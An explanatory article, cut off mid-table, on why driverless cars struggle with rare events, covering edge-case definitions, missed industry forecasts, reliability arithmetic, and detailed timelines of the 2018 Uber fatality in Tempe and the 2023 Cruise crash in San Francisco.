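# Why driverless cars still struggle with unexpected events

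## What counts as an unexpected event for a driverless car

A driverless car has nobody on board who has to be ready to take over. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on, steers, brakes, watches the road and chooses when to change lanes. Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Most of that driving is uneventful. The mistakes that draw attention tend to happen in situations that are rare or whose meaning depends on context, such as a school bus loading children, a lane closed off with cones, or a police officer waving traffic through a junction.

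People often call the small share of situations that driverless cars still can't handle the "last mile" problem. In parcel delivery, the last mile is the final stretch from the depot to the door, but these situations can turn up at any point in a trip. Suppose a car gets 999 of every 1,000 junctions right and crosses 100 a day. It makes one mistake every ten days on average, which a single owner might put up with, but a fleet of 3,000 such cars makes 300 mistakes a day.

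### One second of driving

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a residential street at 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres a second. A van is parked on the right, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb just beyond it. The car has a modular system, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning.

On Waymo's cars, lidar measures distance with laser pulses to give the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds, even in heavy rain, fog or dust. Perception software groups these measurements into objects and gives each one a label, a position and a velocity. It might identify a stationary van and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the road. A prediction module then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian may wait or may step out, and the module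 gives each possibility a probability. The planner generates candidate paths, compares them for collision risk, legality and comfort, and selects one, here perhaps slowing down and moving slightly left. Control software converts the selected path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor data. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British Standards Institution, puts steering within a lane and braking for an emerging hazard on a scale of milliseconds, and choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic on a scale of seconds.

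The planner in such a design works only from the list of objects that the perception software produces. If the software can label a stop sign and a pedestrian but can't record that the pedestrian is holding the sign, the planner never receives that information.

End-to-end learning removes the need for a list of object labels. Engineers train one model to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into steering and braking commands, adjusting it until its outputs match good driving. The software needs no separate step to identify a pedestrian. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such networks. A sign in somebody's hand can affect the car's behaviour even if no engineer created a label for it, provided the model learned from its training examples to respond to such signs. But engineers cannot easily find out why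 the car did what it did, so Waymo describes pure end-to-end systems as running the risk of "black box failures".

The two designs have partly merged. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's commercial cars run on a large model that the company trains end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that this model still produces explicit objects and road layouts along the way, and that a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates, but Waymo competes with companies that use this method, and its accompanying post contains no comparative test results. When handling unexpected events, both designs still depend on what they learned from examples, whether engineers trained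 a perception module on labelled images or a whole driver on recorded journeys.

### Who has to cope when something goes wrong

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary and defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise at all times and respond to whatever the system misses. At Level 4, the automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop without human help when it cannot continue, so anyone inside is a passenger.

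The automation levels divide up responsibility for driving rather than measure a system's skill. The manufacturer assigns the level, and under the standard, a person who ignores the road while using driver-support features is still the driver. If a Level 2 system fails to recognise a road worker's signal, the human behind the wheel should brake. On a driverless trip in a Level 4 car, nobody is there to do so, and the failure directly affects how the car behaves.

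The "stated conditions" in that definition are what engineers call the operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the maker has approved the system to drive. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles, on tracks where barriers keep everyone else out. Driving at the same level on a city street is far harder. A company can exclude snow or motorways from the domain, but it cannot exclude a person who walks into the road with a sign. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its approved domain.

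When the automated driving system (ADS) cannot continue, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. The car may pull off the road or just stop in its lane, which can create another hazard. The system must also detect that something is wrong, so a car that misclassifies a scene with high confidence may keep driving.

Remote assistance covers some of the remaining cases. A person elsewhere answers questions sent by the car or suggests a path while the ADS keeps driving. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US federal accident investigator, records one such question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" In remote driving, by contrast, the person steers, accelerates or brakes the car directly.

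### Four ways to be an edge case

The industry calls an unexpected event an "edge case", but people use the term differently. In ordinary use, it suggests something odd, such as somebody walking down the street with a disco ball, an example that Ed Olson, head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, likes to give (Tech Brew, 2026). BSI defines an edge case more narrowly, in engineering terms, as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and calls a combination of two or more such values a "corner case".

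In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, instead defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents or lacks, whether or not people find it unusual. In his slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), he defines it more briefly as "something insufficiently addressed in training". This is the most useful of the definitions for understanding failures, because it is based on what the system has had a chance to learn.

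Koopman describes several ways in which training data can fail to cover a situation. Plotted on a chart, the data could form one cluster of points from dry roads and another from wet ones.

- **A point between the clusters.** The rain has stopped and the road is damp, with no puddles. The system has no examples of this state and may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet.
- **A point far outside them.** The road has frozen or flooded. Nothing in the data gives the system a basis for a response.
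- **A legitimate event too rare to have been collected.** Spilled oil or sand can make a dry road slippery. This belongs to ordinary dry-weather driving, and a perfectly representative sample of dry roads could still miss it. Koopman compares it to studying lottery payouts from a million tickets. The odds of the top Powerball prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a sample of that size has roughly one chance in 290 of containing a winner, and the analyst would probably conclude that no such prize exists.
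- **A new combination of familiar things.** Every object in the scene appears many times in the training data, but not in this arrangement, and the arrangement changes what the car ought to do.

Machine-learning researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if it is unlike the model's training data. The term describes ice and floods well, but it is a poor fit for a dry road made slippery by an oil spill, which is part of the distribution and missing only from the training sample. Collecting data in new conditions helps with damp roads and ice, and collecting far more data in the same conditions may eventually capture an oil spill. Combinations of objects are harder to handle because the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of objects.

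### A stop sign, a pole and a person

Koopman's example combines three things that any good training set contains: a stop sign, a pole and a person. In one scene, the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, if they intend to, and then drive on. In the other scene, the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads SLOW.

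Human drivers rarely notice that they make this distinction. Koopman lists several of the cues that support it. Caltrans' *Flagger Control* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic-control manual, sets out rules for flaggers, the workers who direct traffic at roadworks. These rules add more cues and show how easily the cues can fail.

| Cue | Fixed sign | Held sign | How the cue can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
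| Foot of the pole | Set in the ground | Loose | Caltrans favours a staff tall enough to rest on the ground, so both poles may touch it; a parked car can hide either |
| Position | Beside the road | Sometimes in the lane | Flaggers may stand on the shoulder, close to where a fixed sign would be |
| Clothing | Ordinary | High-visibility | A cyclist leaning on a fixed sign may wear a bright vest, and a worker's may be dirty or covered |
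| Roadworks in view | Usually none | Cones, machinery | The works may be round a corner, and flaggers should stand apart from other workers and equipment |
| Advance warning signs | Usually none | Signs ahead of the flagger | Emergencies are exempt from the requirement |
| Posture | A hand resting on the pole | Arm extended, free palm raised towards traffic | A pedestrian may also raise a hand, to thank a driver or wave one on |
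| Digital map | Shows a stop sign | Shows none | The map may be missing or out of date, or the worker may stand beside a sign that it does show |
| Change over time | None | The face turns from STOP to SLOW | The cue arrives only after a wait, and California allows some paddles with STOP on both sides |

No single row is conclusive, so a system has to weigh several unreliable cues together. It can learn the weights only from scenes in which those cues occur together. If its training data contain many fixed stop signs and very few handheld ones, the rule that best fits the data is that a red octagon means stop and then go.

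The industry has known for years that there are many such cases. In a 2020 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of Tesla's computer-vision work, described stop signs on school buses, on swinging gates and in workers' hands. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, quotes him as saying "You cannot do just 95 percent" of cases. Koopman adds a crossing guard's paddle left hanging upside down, which drivers should disregard, and a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

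Carscoops describes videos in which an Arizona content creator, Jason Carr, appears to make Waymo cars stop by showing them a shirt with a stop sign on it, even from the pavement, though less consistently at night. Carr guesses that the software mistakes him for a construction worker. The videos cannot confirm this, because a car stopping for a pedestrian near the road looks the same from outside as one stopping for a sign. Futurism reports a clip in which a Waymo car stops and does not turn left in front of a construction worker who is making hand signals while pointing a stop sign at it. The cause is also unclear here, and the car may have been obeying the sign.

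### Rare for whom, and how bad

Under Koopman's definition, a situation that is common on the street can still be an edge case. His examples include heavy parkas in summer, ice cream trucks in winter, and high-visibility vests for a system whose developers kept their test cars away from roadworks. Yellow raincoats are common in cities, but his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. An unusual situation can also be routine for a system that has had enough practice with it, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations, where drivers give way to fighter jets.

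Koopman stretches the definition when he argues that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it has met an edge case. Some mistakes come from faults in hand-written planning rules, which have little to do with training data. And if every error counts as an edge case, the label cannot explain any particular error. Still, his definition prevents a company from using the label as an excuse, because calling an incident an edge case admits a gap in the car's training without showing how often the situation arises.

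The risk from an unexpected event depends on both how often it happens and how much harm it can do. For example, a car that mistakes a fixed stop sign for a hand-held one may wait too long and block the street. A car that makes the opposite mistake stops, then drives into the roadworks, possibly towards oncoming traffic in the only open lane. Even if the second error were a hundred times rarer, it could account for most of the danger. Koopman also counts a potentially severe event that happens to hurt nobody as a safety problem, because a similar event may hurt someone next time.

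A large fleet encounters rare events far more often than a single driver does. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to cover ten million miles, so they can reasonably ignore an event that occurs once in that distance. A fleet that drives 200 million miles should expect to encounter it about twenty times. Koopman expects the events of open-road driving to have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each very rare but together too frequent to ignore.

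## Predictions that driverless cars were about to arrive, and what happened

### The DARPA races

Races held in the 2000s convinced many engineers that driverless cars were close, but few rare events could happen on the courses. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the first race in March 2004 and offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest with nobody on board. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

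The third race, in November 2007, was closer to ordinary driving. Eleven vehicles set out on a course of about 60 miles through the streets of a closed air force base in California, obeying traffic law and merging with cars driven by professionals. DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights, and it gave the teams a digital map of the roads in advance. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won. The field had gone from seven miles of desert to a mock town in under four years, and a real town seemed the obvious next step.

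Google hired several of the leading competitors for the self-driving project it started in 2009 and renamed Waymo in 2016. One of them, Chris Urmson, had been technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team and later ran the project.

### Who promised what, and by when

In September 2012, California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed a law at Google's headquarters that set rules for self-driving cars on the state's roads. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience the technology (*Google's Sergey Brin*, 2012). Jackson (2012), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California*, reported a hope of "five years or less". Brin was more cautious about sales, which he expected within a decade. Some legal questions were also unresolved. Brown did not know who would get the ticket if a self-driving car ran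 a red light, but he told reporters, "That will be the easiest thing to work out" (WGBH, 2012).

Three years later, Urmson indicated that a self-driving car might be on sale in about four years. His goal was that his 12-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. Most car executives at the time were predicting a decade or more, according to Fortune (2015). But by the end of 2017, Ford and General Motors had both announced dates at most five years away, and Lyft, the ride-hailing company, expected to move most of its passengers in autonomous cars by 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave new dates almost every year, in interviews and at press and investor events. Several were for "robotaxis", or self-driving taxis.

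| Date | Who | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Three years late: Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Oct 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | A self-driving car on sale | 2019 | Missed; Waymo sells rides and has never sold a car |
| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed; Tesla's customers still had to supervise |
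| Aug 2016 | Ford | A Level 4 car without steering wheel or pedals, in high-volume taxi service | 2021 | Missed |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Oct 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Nov 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise first carried the public without a driver in 2022 |
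| Apr 2019 | Musk | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none that year |
| Oct 2025 | Musk | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | By November he spoke only of doubling a fleet that had begun with 30 |
| Late 2025 | Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo | One million trips a week | End of 2026 | 500,000 a week in March 2026 |

The Austin figures come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), who also keeps a list of twenty forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so the list leaves out the cautious executives whom Fortune had described. The record is still remarkable, because random error would have made some of the eighteen too pessimistic.

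Mawakana's forecast is the closest to being met. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes her telling people to "expect" one million weekly trips by the end of the year. Unlike Ford and Lyft, she was extrapolating from a service that already existed.

### The retreat

In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, which then concentrated on trucks. Lyft sold its own unit to Toyota a few months later. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their jointly funded driverless-car company, and Ford said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Apple abandoned its car in February 2024 after about ten years of work. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis that December, a year after a serious crash took them off the road.

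Waymo also gave up its truck programme in 2023, and its passenger fleet is far smaller than it once planned. In 2018, it announced agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. When it recalled its entire driverless fleet in November 2026, it had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), or about one for every eighteen in the 2018 agreements.

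### What did arrive

Even so, Waymo's fleet has roughly tripled since May 2025, when Brooks put it at 1,500. Weekly paid rides doubled from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, when Waymo operated in ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In November 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) put the number of metropolitan areas at 15, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), citing the company, gave 13 for the same week.

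Waymo does not necessarily serve the whole of a city on the list. In Las Vegas, it served 24 square miles in October 2026. That month it added nearly 250 square miles across five other areas, and it hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways (motorways) in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars had tried to drive through roadworks, and resumed in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts. On 11 November 2026, after further incidents, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

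By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles with no human driver in the five areas its safety analysis covers. People in the United States drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so together they cover that distance in about 45 minutes.

Other American services are much smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. According to Brooks's account of mid-2026, Tesla's robotaxis still had an employee on board or in a car following behind. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis by late 2025. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of that October, the number Waymo had reached that April.

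### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a ride in one of Google's cars in "2014 or something like that". It drove perfectly around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He now sees a "demo-to-product gap" between a working demonstration and a finished product, which he thinks is widest where mistakes have serious consequences. He dates the first demonstrations to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself on roads.

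He explains the gap by what he calls a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved the first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and in his experience each one takes about as much work as the one before. He reckons that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there and that more remain.

The table shows why a good ride misled so many people. Its figures assume that each mile is an independent trial, which is not true on real roads, but the orders of magnitude are still right.

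| Miles without a failure | Average distance between failures | Chance of a flawless 10-mile ride | Failures in 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 miles | 35% | 27 million |
| 99% | 100 miles | 90% | 2.7 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 miles | 99% | 270,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 27,000 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 miles | 99.99% | 2,700 |
| 99.9999% | 1 million miles | 99.999% | 270 |

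A passenger cannot tell from one 10-mile ride whether a car fails once every 1,000 miles or once every million. About 99 in 100 passengers would have a ride without a failure in the less reliable car, and nearly all would in the other. But if the less reliable car were driven 12,000 miles a year, it would fail about once a month.

Human crash rates give a rough standard for how reliable a driverless car has to be. American police recorded about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, or one for every 530,000 miles driven, which is between five and six nines of reliability per mile. Deaths came to about 1.26 per 100 million miles, or one per 79 million, which is close to eight nines. These rates only roughly describe a single driver, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many minor ones are never reported to the police. Patel gives a figure of one human mistake "every 400,000 miles or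 every seven years", without a source. The two intervals don't match, because someone driving 12,000 miles a year would need 33 years to cover 400,000 miles.

A car that succeeds on 99.9% of miles would therefore have to become about 530 times more reliable before its failures were as rare as recorded crashes. That is 2.7 more nines, which would take four and a half to seven years at the rate Karpathy remembers from Tesla. Matching the rate of deaths would take almost five more nines. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the car's failures are not crashes. It might stop for no reason, or need help at a blocked junction. But a company that wants to remove the human has to know how many failures would have become crashes without one, and it can only estimate that.

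Proving reliability takes longer still. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 530,000 miles, a company would need to drive it about 1.6 million miles without a crash. When Brin made his forecast in 2012, Google's cars had covered 300,000 miles, with people on board to intervene. An average human driver would probably have driven that far without a police-reported crash.

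Karpathy's claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is an impression from one company, and he was not sure whether he had seen two nines or three. It may also be too optimistic. Engineers who want to study a hundred failures need about 100,000 miles of driving if the car fails every 1,000 miles, but 100 million miles if it fails every million. The work stays constant only if, with each nine, the fleet grows tenfold or the tools for finding and recreating rare events become ten times better.

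Patel suggested a different explanation to Karpathy: the industry had spent much of the decade on basic perception and on giving the software enough common sense to cope with, say, somebody waving traffic down the road. Today's large language and vision models already have some of that ability, so the industry might not face the same delay again. Karpathy did not fully agree. He thinks that these models remain fallible and that nobody quite knows how much understanding they provide without further work. Both explanations fit the missed dates of 2017 to 2021, but Patel's would allow much faster progress over the next few years.

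### Chosen routes and money to raise

Companies also chose which test drives the public saw. In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving itself to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance. According to a January 2023 Reuters report, he also said that drivers had taken over during practice runs and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park, neither of which viewers saw in the video.

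Forecasts also brought in money. Brooks argues that many people paid Tesla for self-driving software because Musk had told them their own cars would soon earn money as taxis. When Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round in February, it said it was laying the groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities that year. Karpathy said much of the optimism in AI forecasts generally is "honestly just fundraising", along with attempts to get attention.

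Incentives can't be the whole explanation. Karpathy had no robotaxi to sell when he took his ride around Palo Alto, and he came away believing much the same thing as the people who did. Incentives better explain why executives kept announcing dates after earlier ones had passed. They may also explain why so few published how often a human had to step in on roads the company had not picked, a figure that would have let outsiders check their claims.

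The goal also changed. According to Brooks, people originally imagined a family car that could drive anywhere its owner sent it. The industry has instead built taxi services, whose operators choose where and in what weather the cars drive, and keep staff on hand to help a car that is stuck. This is an easier problem, which is part of the reason driverless rides exist even though the forecasts about cars for sale have not come true.

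### How the sceptics did

Sceptics made predictions too, and Brooks's are the easiest to check. He spent decades building robots at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he made them because he saw an immense amount of hype. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

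Several of Brooks's predictions have held up well. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. Waymo opened its first public driverless service in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix, so he was narrowly right. He also predicted that driverless taxi services would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached ten markets in February 2026. He made these predictions when General Motors was promising large-scale service for 2019.

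Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest American cities until 2028 at the earliest. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* marked the prediction correct in mid-2026, eighteen months early. Brooks reasoned that Waymo might reach ten cities in 2026 but could not then grow fivefold in 2027. He is probably right, but Waymo was in 13 to 15 metropolitan areas by November, so it would now need to grow only three to four times. Metropolitan areas also undercount cities, since the Bay Area service covers San Francisco and San Jose.

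Brooks's clearest mistake was predicting that driverless taxis would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service already resembled what he had described, and had come "8 years earlier than I predicted". He classes the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than simply wrong, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop.

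The defence is partly reasonable, since the executives of 2017 had promised cars that needed no remote help. But when Brooks scored the fifty-city prediction, he counted services with remote helpers, reasoning that the world had changed. If the same rule applies to San Francisco, his prediction there was eight years too pessimistic. Remote assistance is also very different from having a driver in the car.

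"No earlier than" forecasts are also hard to get wrong, because they fail only if the event happens before the given date. They count as correct even if it never happens. Brooks did set one deadline, predicting that by 2031 a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area to make room for driverless cars. The cars arrived sooner than he expected, but he now says that no city has given such a ban any thought, except perhaps Singapore, and that the prediction is in "grave danger".

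Other sceptics claimed victory too early. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter" might come soon. But the order applied to Cruise, while Waymo kept running and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a stronger case in 2023, when he repeated a 2016 warning about edge cases in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, though he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem since then.

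Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025. That November, a delivery truck stopped outside his house on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks thought it had not detected the driver working behind the truck, so he walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried to pass twice more before turning around. Brooks guesses that it turned around only after a person at Waymo told it where to go.

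## Two crashes that halted driverless programmes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The Waymo outside Brooks's house got stuck without hurting anyone, but two earlier cases of a car misreading its surroundings caused serious harm. In March 2018 a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Both cars recorded what their software was doing, and the published data are detailed enough to follow each crash to within a fraction of a second.

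### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The woman who died was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, the public broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported. Just before 10 p.m., she was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. The road was dry and lit by street lights. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

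NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' final report, explains how the software predicted movement. The software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An object in the "other" class had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history, as if the object had just appeared.

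| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
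| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact. She was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, at right angles to her real direction. The system lost the evidence of her movement between classification and prediction, because it discarded her tracking history each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle.

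Consistently classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assumed that people near a crossing intended to use it, but it assigned no goal to people elsewhere. It could predict that those people would cross only by using their measured speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB says in one passage that the system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing, and in another that it could identify pedestrians but could not anticipate that they would cross away from one. Both passages describe a design that made no allowance for jaywalking.

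Uber knew that people crossed the road in the middle of a block. Its test cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The city later counted 66 people on foot along the same stretch in a day, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's training course used motorised dummies so that new operators could practise for jaywalkers, but its software did not account for them.

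### A second without braking

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule for emergencies then made the system withhold braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During this "action suppression", the system checked whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the system did not sound an alert. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

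After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The lost tracking history probably made more difference than the second in which the software suppressed braking, although that second is the most startling detail in the report. The software limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach the maximum braking allowed. A rough calculation from those limits suggests that braking without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. If the car had started braking when the radar first detected Herzberg, it could have stopped before reaching her with about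 a quarter of the braking that the software allowed.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With the standard braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

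### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

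Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's light oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Their evidence suggests that Uber played a larger part than this order implies, because it made the operator its main safeguard in an emergency and then made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the second person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

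Uber also knew that operators were breaking its phone rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless someone reported an infraction. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Human supervision has a more general weakness, which psychologists call automation complacency. The research that investigators reviewed found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. An operator is therefore likely to pay less attention as the system improves, well before it can work safely without supervision.

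Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. It closed the Tempe operation in May and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then the software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, could predict that any pedestrian might cross the road, and braked immediately in an emergency. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Testing was still limited to that loop when the investigators reported in November 2019, and a year later Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora.

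### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's robotaxi had no operator to take over. The account of what it did comes mainly from Cruise (2024), a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission containing two documents the company had paid for: a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, and a technical annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet-law centre at Stanford, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the annex is heavily redacted. The annex's timings are precise, but its judgements about what was avoidable warrant more scepticism.

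At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on the edge of Market Street. The light turned green and both crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane, then paused in the Nissan's. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
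|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan, which has carried her forward and is veering right |
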